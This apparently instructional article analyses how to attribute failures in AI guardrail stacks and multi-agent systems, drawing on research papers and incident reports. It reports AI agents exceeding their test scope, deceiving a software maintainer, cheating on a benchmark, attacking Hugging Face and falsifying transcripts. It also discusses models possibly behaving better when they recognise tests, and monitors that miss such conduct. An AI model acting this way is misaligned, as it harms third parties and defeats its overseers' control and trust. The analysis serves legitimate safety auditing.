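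A company deciding whether to keep paying for B should look at how much B adds to the system the company actually runs. B also has some value as a backup. If A is out of service 1% of the time, B's average benefit with overlapping misses is (0.99 × 2) + (0.01 × 80), or about 2.8 points. With independent misses, it is about 8.7 points. So unless A is often out of service, B's ability to catch replies that A misses matters much more than its ability to stand in for A.

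Filters built on the same model or trained on similar examples will probably have overlapping misses. Running both filters on the same harmful replies and counting the ones that both miss measures this overlap. Ordinary logs can be misleading because, when filters run in sequence, the later one receives only what the earlier one let through. For example, filter B might appear to catch only 20% of the harmful replies that reach it when it runs after filter A. If the company reversed the order, B might appear to catch 80% and A only 60%.

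### Four guards added in one order

Published tests of guardrails can have a similar problem. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, a system that protects AI agents that search the web and write reports. Separate guards check the user's question, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. Most of the guards can rewrite the material or stop the process, depending on how serious a problem is.

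The researchers added the guards one at a time and tested them on 828 queries. OpenAI's o4-mini model both did the research and ran the guards.

| Guards in place | Defence success | Gain in points | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | 12.65 | 6.39% |
| Input, plan | 48.43% | 3.37 | 6.51% |
| Input, plan, research | 50.12% | 1.69 | 6.75% |
| Input, plan, research, output | 53.73% | 3.61 | 6.51% |

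Huang and colleagues conclude that the input guard contributes most, and in this order it does account for 12.65 of the 21.32 points gained. But the 12.65 is the effect of adding one guard alone, so it counts any harmful query that a later guard would also have stopped. The output guard's 3.61 is a leave-one-out effect, so we can't rank the stages by comparing the two figures.

In practice, the input guard has to run first because the question arrives before there is a plan or a report, but researchers can still test the output guard without it. Six more configurations would give both measures for every guard: the plan, research and output guards each alone, and the full system without each of the input, plan and research guards.

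The conclusion may still be right. With o4-mini, the input guard missed 36% of the problems it should have caught, and the output guard missed 61%. But if the output guard checked only material that the earlier guards had passed, its cases were probably harder.

All four guards used the same model, so they may well have had similar blind spots. In this test, switching them to a better model, GPT-5, raised defence success from 53.73% to 62.53%. That gain of 8.80 points was about the same as the combined 8.67 points from adding the plan, research and output guards.

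### Requests that a filter refuses by mistake

It is easy to criticise a company for leaving out a filter if nobody counts the legitimate requests the filter would have refused. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured both how well a filter caught harmful requests and how often it refused safe ones. They filtered requests to a small language model using Jev, a model that gives a probability instead of a written answer. They tested it on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones from a collection designed to detect needless refusals.

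| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter on prompts | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Filter on prompts, plus a check on some answers | 5.6% | 4.0% |

In the last setup, Jev blocked only the prompts it rated most dangerous and let through those it rated safe. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer and Jev checked the answer. This setup allowed an answer to "What is suicide?", a prompt the simpler filter had blocked.

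To find the effect of the answer check, the researchers worked out what would have happened without it. The check reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40, but increased the number of safe prompts refused from 4 to 10. So 6 of the 13 answers it blocked were responses to safe prompts.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose only 1 in 100 requests were harmful and the rest resembled the study's safe prompts. In every 10,000 requests, the check would prevent about one answer to a harmful prompt and cause about 238 needless refusals. The real number of needless refusals would probably be much lower, since most ordinary requests don't sound dangerous, but the example shows why a company might reasonably leave out a guardrail that works.

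A simpler change may also give the same protection. Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the threshold at which the simple filter blocked a prompt, which reduced needless refusals to the same 4.0%, with 4.6% of harmful prompts answered instead of 5.6%. Adjusting the thresholds of the more complicated setup brought its figure down to 3.9%, but they had chosen those thresholds using the same prompts they tested on. When they chose thresholds on some prompts and tested them on others, the two approaches did equally well, and the best version of the complicated setup no longer used the answer check. Before blaming a company for not checking answers, an investigator should find out whether a different threshold would have given the same protection.

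### The UK incident of July 2026

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

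Several conditions contributed:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them.
- The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's scope.
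- Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people.
- General security monitoring detected the activity afterwards, but AISI had no system designed to watch the runs as they happened.
- Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Open internet access was a but-for cause, or a "causal factor" in the terms of the European railway regulation, because without it the agents could not have reached anyone outside the test. The faulty prompt looks more like a contributing factor, since agents sometimes behaved the same way with a correct prompt. The disabled filters are hard to classify without knowing whether they would have blocked these actions.

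The choice of model made a large difference. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in 44 runs combined. This comparison is fair only if the models faced the faulty prompt about equally often.

It is less clear which of these conditions were abnormal. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in tests of advanced AI, but it was already using tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, so the open access was unusual for AISI. AISI also accepts that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable, which seems more relevant to fault than how common the practice was.

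The instructions were missing for a similar reason. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed them. It left out one guardrail because it was relying on another, the model's training, which also failed.

### Running the incident again in simulation

Later in 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested some of these explanations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. When an agent's record becomes too long, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attempt on the software project, edited it and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

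Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model still continued in all 25 runs with all 16 pieces in place. When the researchers asked it directly, about four pieces were usually enough for it to acknowledge that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task. Lack of information therefore doesn't seem to have been a but-for cause, at least at this late stage of the run.

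An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They understandably find those three worrying, but the other 22 are good evidence that AISI's failure to state limits mattered. They added the prohibition only after all 16 pieces of information, so we don't know how well it would have worked without that information. They also put it in the summary, whereas a real test would usually state such limits in its original instructions.

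The baseline also differed from the real incident. The original summary used misleading words such as "persona" for real people, and the researchers replaced them with neutral language in every version, so their results don't show how much the original wording contributed.

They also built 100 other simulated cyber tests and gave them to eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. A low rate isn't always a sign of restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, not that the action was harmful or out of scope. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said its tool results were fabricated.

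These experiments varied the model and the information it had, but the developers' filters were off throughout. The experiments therefore can't show how many attempts the filters would have stopped, or how much responsibility belongs to the filters, the internet access and the model.

### Why newer models did better

Anthropic published its assessment of the incident on the same day as AISI's. It called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had also accepted that failures in both security controls and model behaviour contributed.

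Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says they disagree about why newer models did better. In an earlier assessment of similar incidents, Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training of Mythos 5. It could not find a single one, but it saw less biased reasoning in later models and suggested that updated training was responsible.

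AISI is less confident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have behaved better because they recognised the test, and might behave worse in real work. Both explanations could be partly true. To separate them, researchers would need tests that the models can't distinguish from ordinary tasks.

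The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulations, according to eWeek, severely harmful actions occurred in roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and 30% with its successor, Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rate of attempted delivery was 60% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions, but a newer model can look almost perfectly safe in one set of tests and still do badly in another.

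In its October post on the investigation, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The two-filter example helps explain why. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss the same things that the model gets wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's faulty reasoning made them look justified. A network control that blocks access to outside systems doesn't rely on that reasoning, so it is less likely to fail at the same time as the model.

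## Tracing a failure through a sequence of actions

The garden shop's three rules all act on a single reply, so their order doesn't matter. But a team of AI agents works in steps, and each step depends on the ones before it. An early action may do harm only by setting up a later one, and a later action may matter only because it could have repaired an earlier mistake and didn't.

### Paying the rule that came before

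Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s, in programs that learned by adjusting a large set of rules. Each rule had a condition and an action. When a rule fired, it posted a message that could satisfy another rule's condition and trigger that rule. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) asked which early rules should get credit for "setting the stage" for a later success.

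In Holland's method, every rule has a strength, which estimates how useful it is. When several rules could fire, the program calculates a bid for each and fires the highest bidders:

bid = c × specificity × strength.

Here c is a small constant, such as 1/8, and rules with more detailed conditions have higher specificity. A rule that fires loses the amount it bid, and the rules whose messages let it fire split that amount equally. If the program receives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

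Suppose rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C earns a reward of 40. Each rule starts with a strength of 80 and bids one-eighth of it, or 10. In the first run, each rule gives up its bid. A receives B's bid, B receives C's bid, and C receives the reward.

| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After run 1 | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| After run 2 | 80 | 83.75 | 136.25 |
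| After run 3 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 159.2 |

Only C gains in the first run. Its higher strength then raises its bid, so B gains in the second run and A in the third. A penalty would travel backwards in the same way. The program doesn't need a record of the whole sequence, because each payment goes back only one step.

The known weakness is that credit moves slowly, taking about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the reward. Holland thought this objection misleading, because some rules can bridge a long sequence. A "going home" rule, for example, might stay active from the start of a journey to its end, whatever the route and errands. It would share in the reward on arrival, and pass part of it to the rule that started the journey the next time that rule fired. But this works only if the program has such a rule. Three years later, Grefenstette (1988) was still working on long sequences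 of rules between rewards, in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*. *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate, and reported better results from a modified version in limited experiments.

The payments help to separate a rule that sets up the conditions for C from one that merely comes before it. If a rule posts the message C needs but doesn't bring about the situation C needs, C will often fail to fire. The rule then pays its bid, gets nothing back and gradually loses strength. However, if it is active at the same time as the rule that did bring about the situation, the two split C's payment equally, a case Holland left aside.

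The bucket brigade learns from repetition, which is a bigger obstacle for accident investigators. After a single failed run, they have only a record of what happened and whatever they can find out by changing it.

### The decisive error

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents usually look for one step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the original run, and let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a step, we replace the agent's action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and work out how the rest would have gone. If τ′ is the new run, the step was a decisive error when

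Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Zhang and colleagues use the but-for test with a correct action as the baseline. If several steps qualify as but-for causes, they choose the earliest.

It isn't entirely clear what should happen after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, adopt the same definition but let the rest of the run unfold from the correction. Suppose one agent makes a mistake at step 2, another makes an unrelated mistake at step 6, and either is enough to spoil the result. If the later actions are adjusted to be correct, correcting step 2 rescues the run. If they are left to unfold and step 6 still goes wrong, correcting either step alone doesn't rescue the run, so it has no decisive error.

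*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition and looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, the paper treats the run as recoverable until that agent misses it.

For example, one of the garden shop's agents looks up a dose and copies 50 grams instead of 5. A second agent, whose job is to compare the figure with the data sheet, misses the mistake. A third sends the approved answer to the customer.

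| Step | Would a correct action have saved the run? | Could a later agent still have saved it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying the wrong figure | Yes | Yes, the checker |
| 2. Approving it | Yes | No |
| 3. Sending it | No, the agent did its job correctly | No |

Zhang and colleagues' definition picks step 1, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have helped. Chen and colleagues' definition picks step 2, because the checker could still have prevented the failure. The definitions are consistent about causation and differ only in which cause they pick. Copying and approving were both but-for causes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2.

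Naming the checker depends on a judgement about whose job it was to catch the error, much like the judgements about what is normal for a guardrail. If the shop had no checker, both definitions would identify the copying step. The shop could therefore move the blame away from the agent that copies figures badly by adding a checker that never catches anything, even though customers would get the same answers. An incident report should list both the copying and the checking.

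### Finding the step automatically

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled the team, and these runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

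Three experts chose one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run. The work took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first choices and settled those cases by discussion.

The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Given the whole log at once, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the step more often when it processed the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected, but it still found only 14.2% of the labelled steps. Random guessing would find about 19% in the short runs and 4% in the long ones.

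These methods worked better across many runs than on a single run. All of them correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. A tool too unreliable to explain one incident may therefore still help a company find a recurring weak point.

Accuracy has improved a lot since then. Liao and colleagues start from the wrong final answer and trace back through the information that each step used. They have a model mark where an error entered, which steps passed it on and which errors a later agent corrected. They also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The model then judges, for each of up to four suspects, whether correcting it would have rescued the run. Without the suspects from the tracing, accuracy on the long runs dropped to 1.7%.

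Newer models do about as well without this help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them by simply asking them to find the step.

| Approach | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, with error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 50.0% | 32.8% |
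| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |

None of these models was given the correct answer to the original question. The order of the last three rows means little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones. With 28 long runs, each one changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. Finding the agent is easier, and Claude Opus 5 named the right one in 82% of the long runs.

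*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 53.2% of the short runs, slightly more than any approach in the table. But its method uses the correct answer to the question, which an investigator may not have.

A tool that does well on one collection of runs may do badly on another. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found 63.3% of the faulty steps in new runs from the collection it was trained on. On another collection, Who&When, it found 20.1% without further training. Even so, giving its suggestions to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised the larger model's accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

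Across short and long runs, the best of these approaches find the labelled step a little under half the time. They are a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but an auditor should check the result before reporting it.

### What fuller records add

Failures in Who&When are hard to trace partly because its logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. If an agent searches for the wrong year, the log may not show whether it misread its instructions or another agent gave it the wrong year. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause from these logs in at least 21% of cases.

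The researchers collected 220 failed runs of their own from three systems, one of which writes software. The records include every agent's inputs, the exchanges with tools and the design of the system. A model that could search the full records found the right agent in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the information about the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Both fell by 12 or 13 points, which for steps was over two-fifths of the original accuracy.

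Chen and colleagues also kept each system in a form they could rerun. Letting the model check its answers by rerunning the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy only slightly, to 33.3%. Keeping complete records seems to be the cheaper improvement, and a company has to start before anything goes wrong.

A model that answers poorly may still contain useful information. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise the labelled step from the internal activity of seven small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the best of three ways of asking found 14.3% of the steps in the short runs, while the probe found 47.6%. In the long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

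That name may be too strong. The probe had learned from labelled runs and the prompted model hadn't, so some of the gap could come from the probe learning patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the experts tended to put them. Zheng and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence that the model itself could use the information. They identified the parts of the model whose attention tended to fall on the faulty step, and used them to push the model's answer towards that step. This raised the same model's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% in the short runs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% in the long ones. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outside auditors couldn't use it on most commercial models.

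### Failures with more than one culprit

All of these scores measure agreement with a label that names one step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. An analyst who thinks the team should have searched the web first will consider it a mistake to start by writing code, but another may see nothing wrong with it. For this reason, In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them, and ask models to reproduce the ranking.

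Models did far better than chance on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for the longer runs, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.13. These results are good evidence that a model can give a reasonable answer on Who&When and still get no credit. But the conclusion by In and colleagues that the poor results on Who&When came from its single labels, and not from any inability of the models, goes too far, because they changed the runs, the models and the scoring as well as the labels.

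Disagreement between experts is also different from joint causation. In the wrong-dose case, two experts could agree that the copying and the failed check were both necessary for the failure, but a label that allows only one step would leave out the other. A ranking by votes lists several steps but doesn't show which of them jointly caused the failure.

Wang and colleagues, who developed DCFA, allow for joint failures. If no single correction would make the run succeed, they define the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find a character missing from a piece of code. At step 8, an agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's symbols. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12, another agent made up a solution, and the team gave the wrong character. The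 researchers judged that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem, and they chose step 12 as the decisive error.

Their way of measuring the reduction favours late steps. They have a model simulate the result with every step up to a certain point corrected, then credit each step with the improvement over correcting only the steps before it. Suppose mistakes at steps 3 and 7 are each enough to spoil the result. Correcting step 3 changes nothing, and then correcting step 7 fixes the result, so step 7 gets all the credit. If they had corrected the steps in reverse order, step 3 would have got it. Adding the shop's rules in only one order causes the same problem.

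For a joint failure, it is better to list the smallest sets of corrections that would have made the run succeed. In the wrong-dose case, correcting either the copying or the check would have been enough. In the case with two independent mistakes, steps 3 and 7 both needed correcting.

### Replaying a run when outcomes vary

The definitions so far assume that a run with a given correction always succeeds or always fails. But language-model agents can act differently each time, so a failed run might succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. One success after correcting a step is therefore very little evidence that the step caused the failure.

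To measure how much a suspect step contributed to a failure, investigators need two sets of reruns. In the first, they restore the system to the moment of that step, repeat the recorded action and let everything afterwards run afresh. In the second, they substitute the correct action and let the rest run. If 30% of the unchanged reruns succeed and 50% of the corrected ones do, correcting the step raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Comparing the corrected reruns with the original failure would wrongly attribute all 50 points to the correction.

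This takes a fair number of runs. With 25 runs of each kind, the measured difference would typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and with 100 of each kind, by about 7. The UK replays of the July 2026 incident used 25 runs per version, which was enough because the prohibition had a large effect.

Even if investigators know that the correction lowers the failure rate by exactly 20 points, from 70% to 50%, they can't tell whether it would have prevented the original failure. Out of every 100 unchanged reruns, 70 fail. If the correction never causes a failure in a run that would have succeeded, it prevents 20 of those 70 failures, or 29%. But if it causes all 30 successful runs to fail, it must prevent 50 of the 70 failures, or 71%. Unless investigators know more about how the correction works, they can only say that the probability it would have prevented the original failure is between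 29% and 71%.

Replay also allows a compromise between the two definitions of the step to blame. Suppose the shop's checker catches 80% of wrong figures, and nothing else can go wrong.

- With the wrong figure in place, 80% of reruns succeed because the checker usually catches it. With the right figure, they all succeed. The copying mistake therefore accounts for 20 points.
- With the wrong figure already approved, no rerun succeeds. If the checker catches it, they all do. The missed check therefore accounts for 100 points.

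If the checker caught only 10% of wrong figures, the copying would account for 90 points and the missed check still for 100. With this measure, the checker gets most of the blame when the team could reasonably rely on it, and the two mistakes get almost equal blame when the team couldn't. Adding a useless checker also no longer brings an advantage, because the copying mistake would then account for the full 100 points.

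### Shares for every action in a simulated crash

Some failures build up from hundreds of small actions, and correcting any one of them would make little difference. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examines such failures in three simulations: an economy with volatile inflation, a stock market and a social network whose members became polarised. Each had 10 or 20 language-model agents and ran for an average of 21 to 34 steps before a measure of risk crossed a threshold that experts had set.

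The researchers used the Shapley formula to divide the final risk among all the actions in a run, often several hundred. To "remove" an action, they replaced it with one that experts considered safe, repeated the remaining actions as recorded and simulated the consequences. They estimated each action's share from 1,000 samples. They checked these estimates against exact values only for runs with 20 actions, where the two agreed closely.

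Shares for single actions can be added, so Tang and colleagues could also compare agents, moments and kinds of behaviour. In the simulated economy, most of the risk had usually built up long before the crisis, while in the other two simulations it mostly appeared just before the threshold. A minority of agents tended to account for much of the risk, and those agents also tended to behave erratically, except in some of the social network runs.

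The researchers tested the shares by replacing the actions that had the highest ones.

| Simulation and model | Change in risk, top 3 actions replaced | Change in risk, top 10 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, GPT-4o mini | −36% | −45% |
| Stock market, GPT-4o mini | −38% | −60% |
| Social network, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −10% | −12% |
| Economy, Qwen-Plus | +32% | −1% |

The method beat the alternatives in most settings, but in the Qwen-Plus economy, replacing the three actions with the highest shares made things worse. As with the shop's rules, we can't predict the result of a particular repair from the shares.

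The shares also leave out how one agent's actions influence another's decisions, because the researchers replayed the other actions as recorded. Suppose one agent's panic selling leads a second agent to sell. When the researchers replace the first sale with a safe action, the second agent still sells, so the first agent gets credit for moving the price but not for provoking the second sale. To include that influence, they would have to let the second agent decide again, as in the replays of a suspect step. This would take far more computation, since agents would have to make new decisions in every sample.

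### Many copies of one agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through a system they all used to install software, and one of them set up the message board there. The agents then worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. This took four hours, according to a short summary of the findings by Greenblatt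 (2026), one of the investigators.

That would have been enough to cheat, as far as METR knows. But the agents believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built this check. The agents spent days looking for ways around it, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

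Methods that score individual agents would do little to help OpenAI prevent another such attack, even when the scores are correct. If the 700 attackers were identical and any ten could have carried out the attack, removing one would have changed nothing, so each would have a leave-one-out effect of 0. Each would become decisive only after 690 others had dropped out, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/691. Its Shapley share would be 1/700.

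The real agents differed from one another. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and one agent acted as a coordinator. While active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

Still, removing the coordinator or the board's founder might not have prevented much. Many agents were already working on the same projects before the coordinator organised them, and other agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one. When so many agents are similar, one can often take over the role of another that is missing.

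It makes more sense to examine what the agents had in common:

- Many had impossible tasks. With tasks they could solve, they would have had less reason to cheat.
- They shared the software-installation system. Without it, they might still have tried to cheat, but mostly alone, and METR found that they reached some milestones together that they could not have reached separately.
- They had the same mistaken belief about the scoring. Without that belief, they could have submitted the flags they had calculated, which would still have been cheating but would have given them little reason to attack Hugging Face.
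- Many ran on the same model, so a tendency from its training could affect hundreds of them at once.

OpenAI could change each of these for every agent at once. The first three look like but-for causes of the attack, though METR's evidence comes mainly from messages and transcripts, which can't show what would have happened otherwise.

The agents researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also had over a thousand very long transcripts to read in a short time, and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

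To test the shared conditions directly, OpenAI could run large groups of agents in a properly sealed environment, with solvable or impossible tasks and with or without a shared installation system. These four configurations would form a smaller version of the shop's table. Each configuration would need several separate groups, because agents that communicate influence one another, so a group of 1,200 would count as one observation, not 1,200.

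## Choosing and running a method in an audit

An auditor usually needs to support a particular decision, and the right method depends on what that decision is.

| Purpose | Method | Data needed | Typical error | What the auditor may report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the system now | Test each possible repair, starting with single deletions | Harm and usefulness under the current rules and under each repair | Adding up the effects of separate deletions | "Without W, the harm rate in these tests was 10 per 1,000." |
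| Explaining one incident | Replay it under different configurations, then apply a named test of actual causation | A complete record, and many replays if outcomes vary | Blaming a rule because it raises the overall rate | "D was a but-for cause. T and W were each enough when combined with D." |
| Dividing costs | Shapley value, with related lines grouped | Harm rates for every configuration, or for a sample of orders | Treating a share as fault, or as the benefit of deleting the rule | "With no rules as the baseline, W's share is 10 of the 30." |
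| Finding dangerous combinations | Covering array to search, then dividends or pair interactions | Many configurations, and more conversations for each | Assuming that rules which are safe alone are safe together | "With T off, W and D together did 12 per 1,000 more harm than the sum of their separate effects." |
| Judging a guardrail | Run the system with and without it | Harmful and safe requests, with the other guardrails running | Testing the guardrail alone, or ignoring needless refusals | "Adding B to A stopped 2 more of every 100 harmful replies." |

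One injury can easily lead to several of these decisions, and the rule that should be assigned most of the cost may not be the one to delete.

### The largest share and the best repair

Suppose the garden shop's managers decide the harm rate must fall to 10 per 1,000. D has the largest leave-one-out effect and the largest Shapley share, but deleting W would lower the rate just enough. Deleting D would lower it to 2 per 1,000, but would also lose the exact figures.

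The choice between them depends on how useful the figures are, which none of the attribution methods measures. If 400 of the 1,000 customers ask for a figure, deleting D instead of W would protect 8 more customers but leave those 400 with only general guidance. Fifty people would lose a figure for each extra injury prevented, which could well be worth it for pool chemicals. But some of the 400 might look up a dose elsewhere and get it wrong, and the shop's harm measure wouldn't count them.

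Deleting W also leaves no margin for error. If 10 of 1,000 test conversations are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per 1,000. Managers who need the true rate to be below 10 per 1,000 should look for a repair that produces fewer than 10 harmful conversations per 1,000 in testing, or run many more conversations.

### Rewriting a rule instead of deleting it

The shop could also keep W and change its wording. Researchers who study systems of many software agents call this norm revision. A norm is a rule about what agents must or must not do. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) distinguish relaxing a set of norms, which allows more behaviour, from strengthening it, which allows less. They call any other replacement an alteration.

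In one of the paper's examples, a 10 km road has a speed limit of 15 km/h, and the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit takes 40 minutes, so the rule itself prevents the designer from meeting that goal. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic or apply it only to the first half of the road. The paper has no experiments, but it is a useful reminder that any part of a rule could be at fault.

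The shop could relax W by telling the assistant to leave out warnings unless the user asks for them *or the reply contains an exact figure*. That would protect the 18 customers whose injuries required both W and D, including the 12 whose injuries also required T. The harm rate would then be between 10 and 12, depending on whether the two customers whose injuries required only W had received a figure. This is no safer than deleting W and may narrowly miss the target, but most replies would stay short.

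Finding the smallest change that works can be hard. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) starts with recorded runs of a system, each labelled good or bad, and looks for a norm that every bad run violates and no good run does. Each norm has a trigger condition, something it then forbids or requires, and a deadline. For example, once a customer has asked for a dose, the assistant must give a warning before the conversation ends.

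Deciding whether a conditional norm can separate good runs from bad ones is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether an existing norm can be corrected within a given number of edits. Sometimes no such norm exists. For example, no single conditional norm separates a good run that passes through states 1, 2 and 3 from a bad run that passes through 1, 1, 2 and 3.

These are worst-case results, and a shop with three rules can try every sensible rewording. For a prompt with hundreds of lines, though, they are a good reason to settle for a small repair that works instead of searching for the smallest. A rule that correctly sorts past runs may also fail to prevent harm in future ones, because agents may behave differently once it is in force, so the shop has to rerun the conversations with whatever wording it chooses.

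### The audit, step by step

For a system like the shop's, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Before running anything, write down what counts as harm, what counts as a useful reply, the target and the baseline for each rule. Whoever judges the replies shouldn't know which rules were in force.
2. List the rules and the other components. Look for duplicates, and group lines that express a single instruction.
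3. Make a frozen copy of the system, including the exact version of the model, and run the tests on the copy.
4. Run the same conversations with all the rules, with none, with each rule removed and with each rule alone. Include a control deletion of a harmless line.
5. If removing rules and adding them give different effects, test pairs or use a factorial design.
6. Replay the incidents themselves, first unchanged and then with one thing changed.
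7. Test the repair that the company intends to use on conversations that played no part in choosing it.
8. Report every configuration tested, the uncertainty in each rate and any disagreement between methods.

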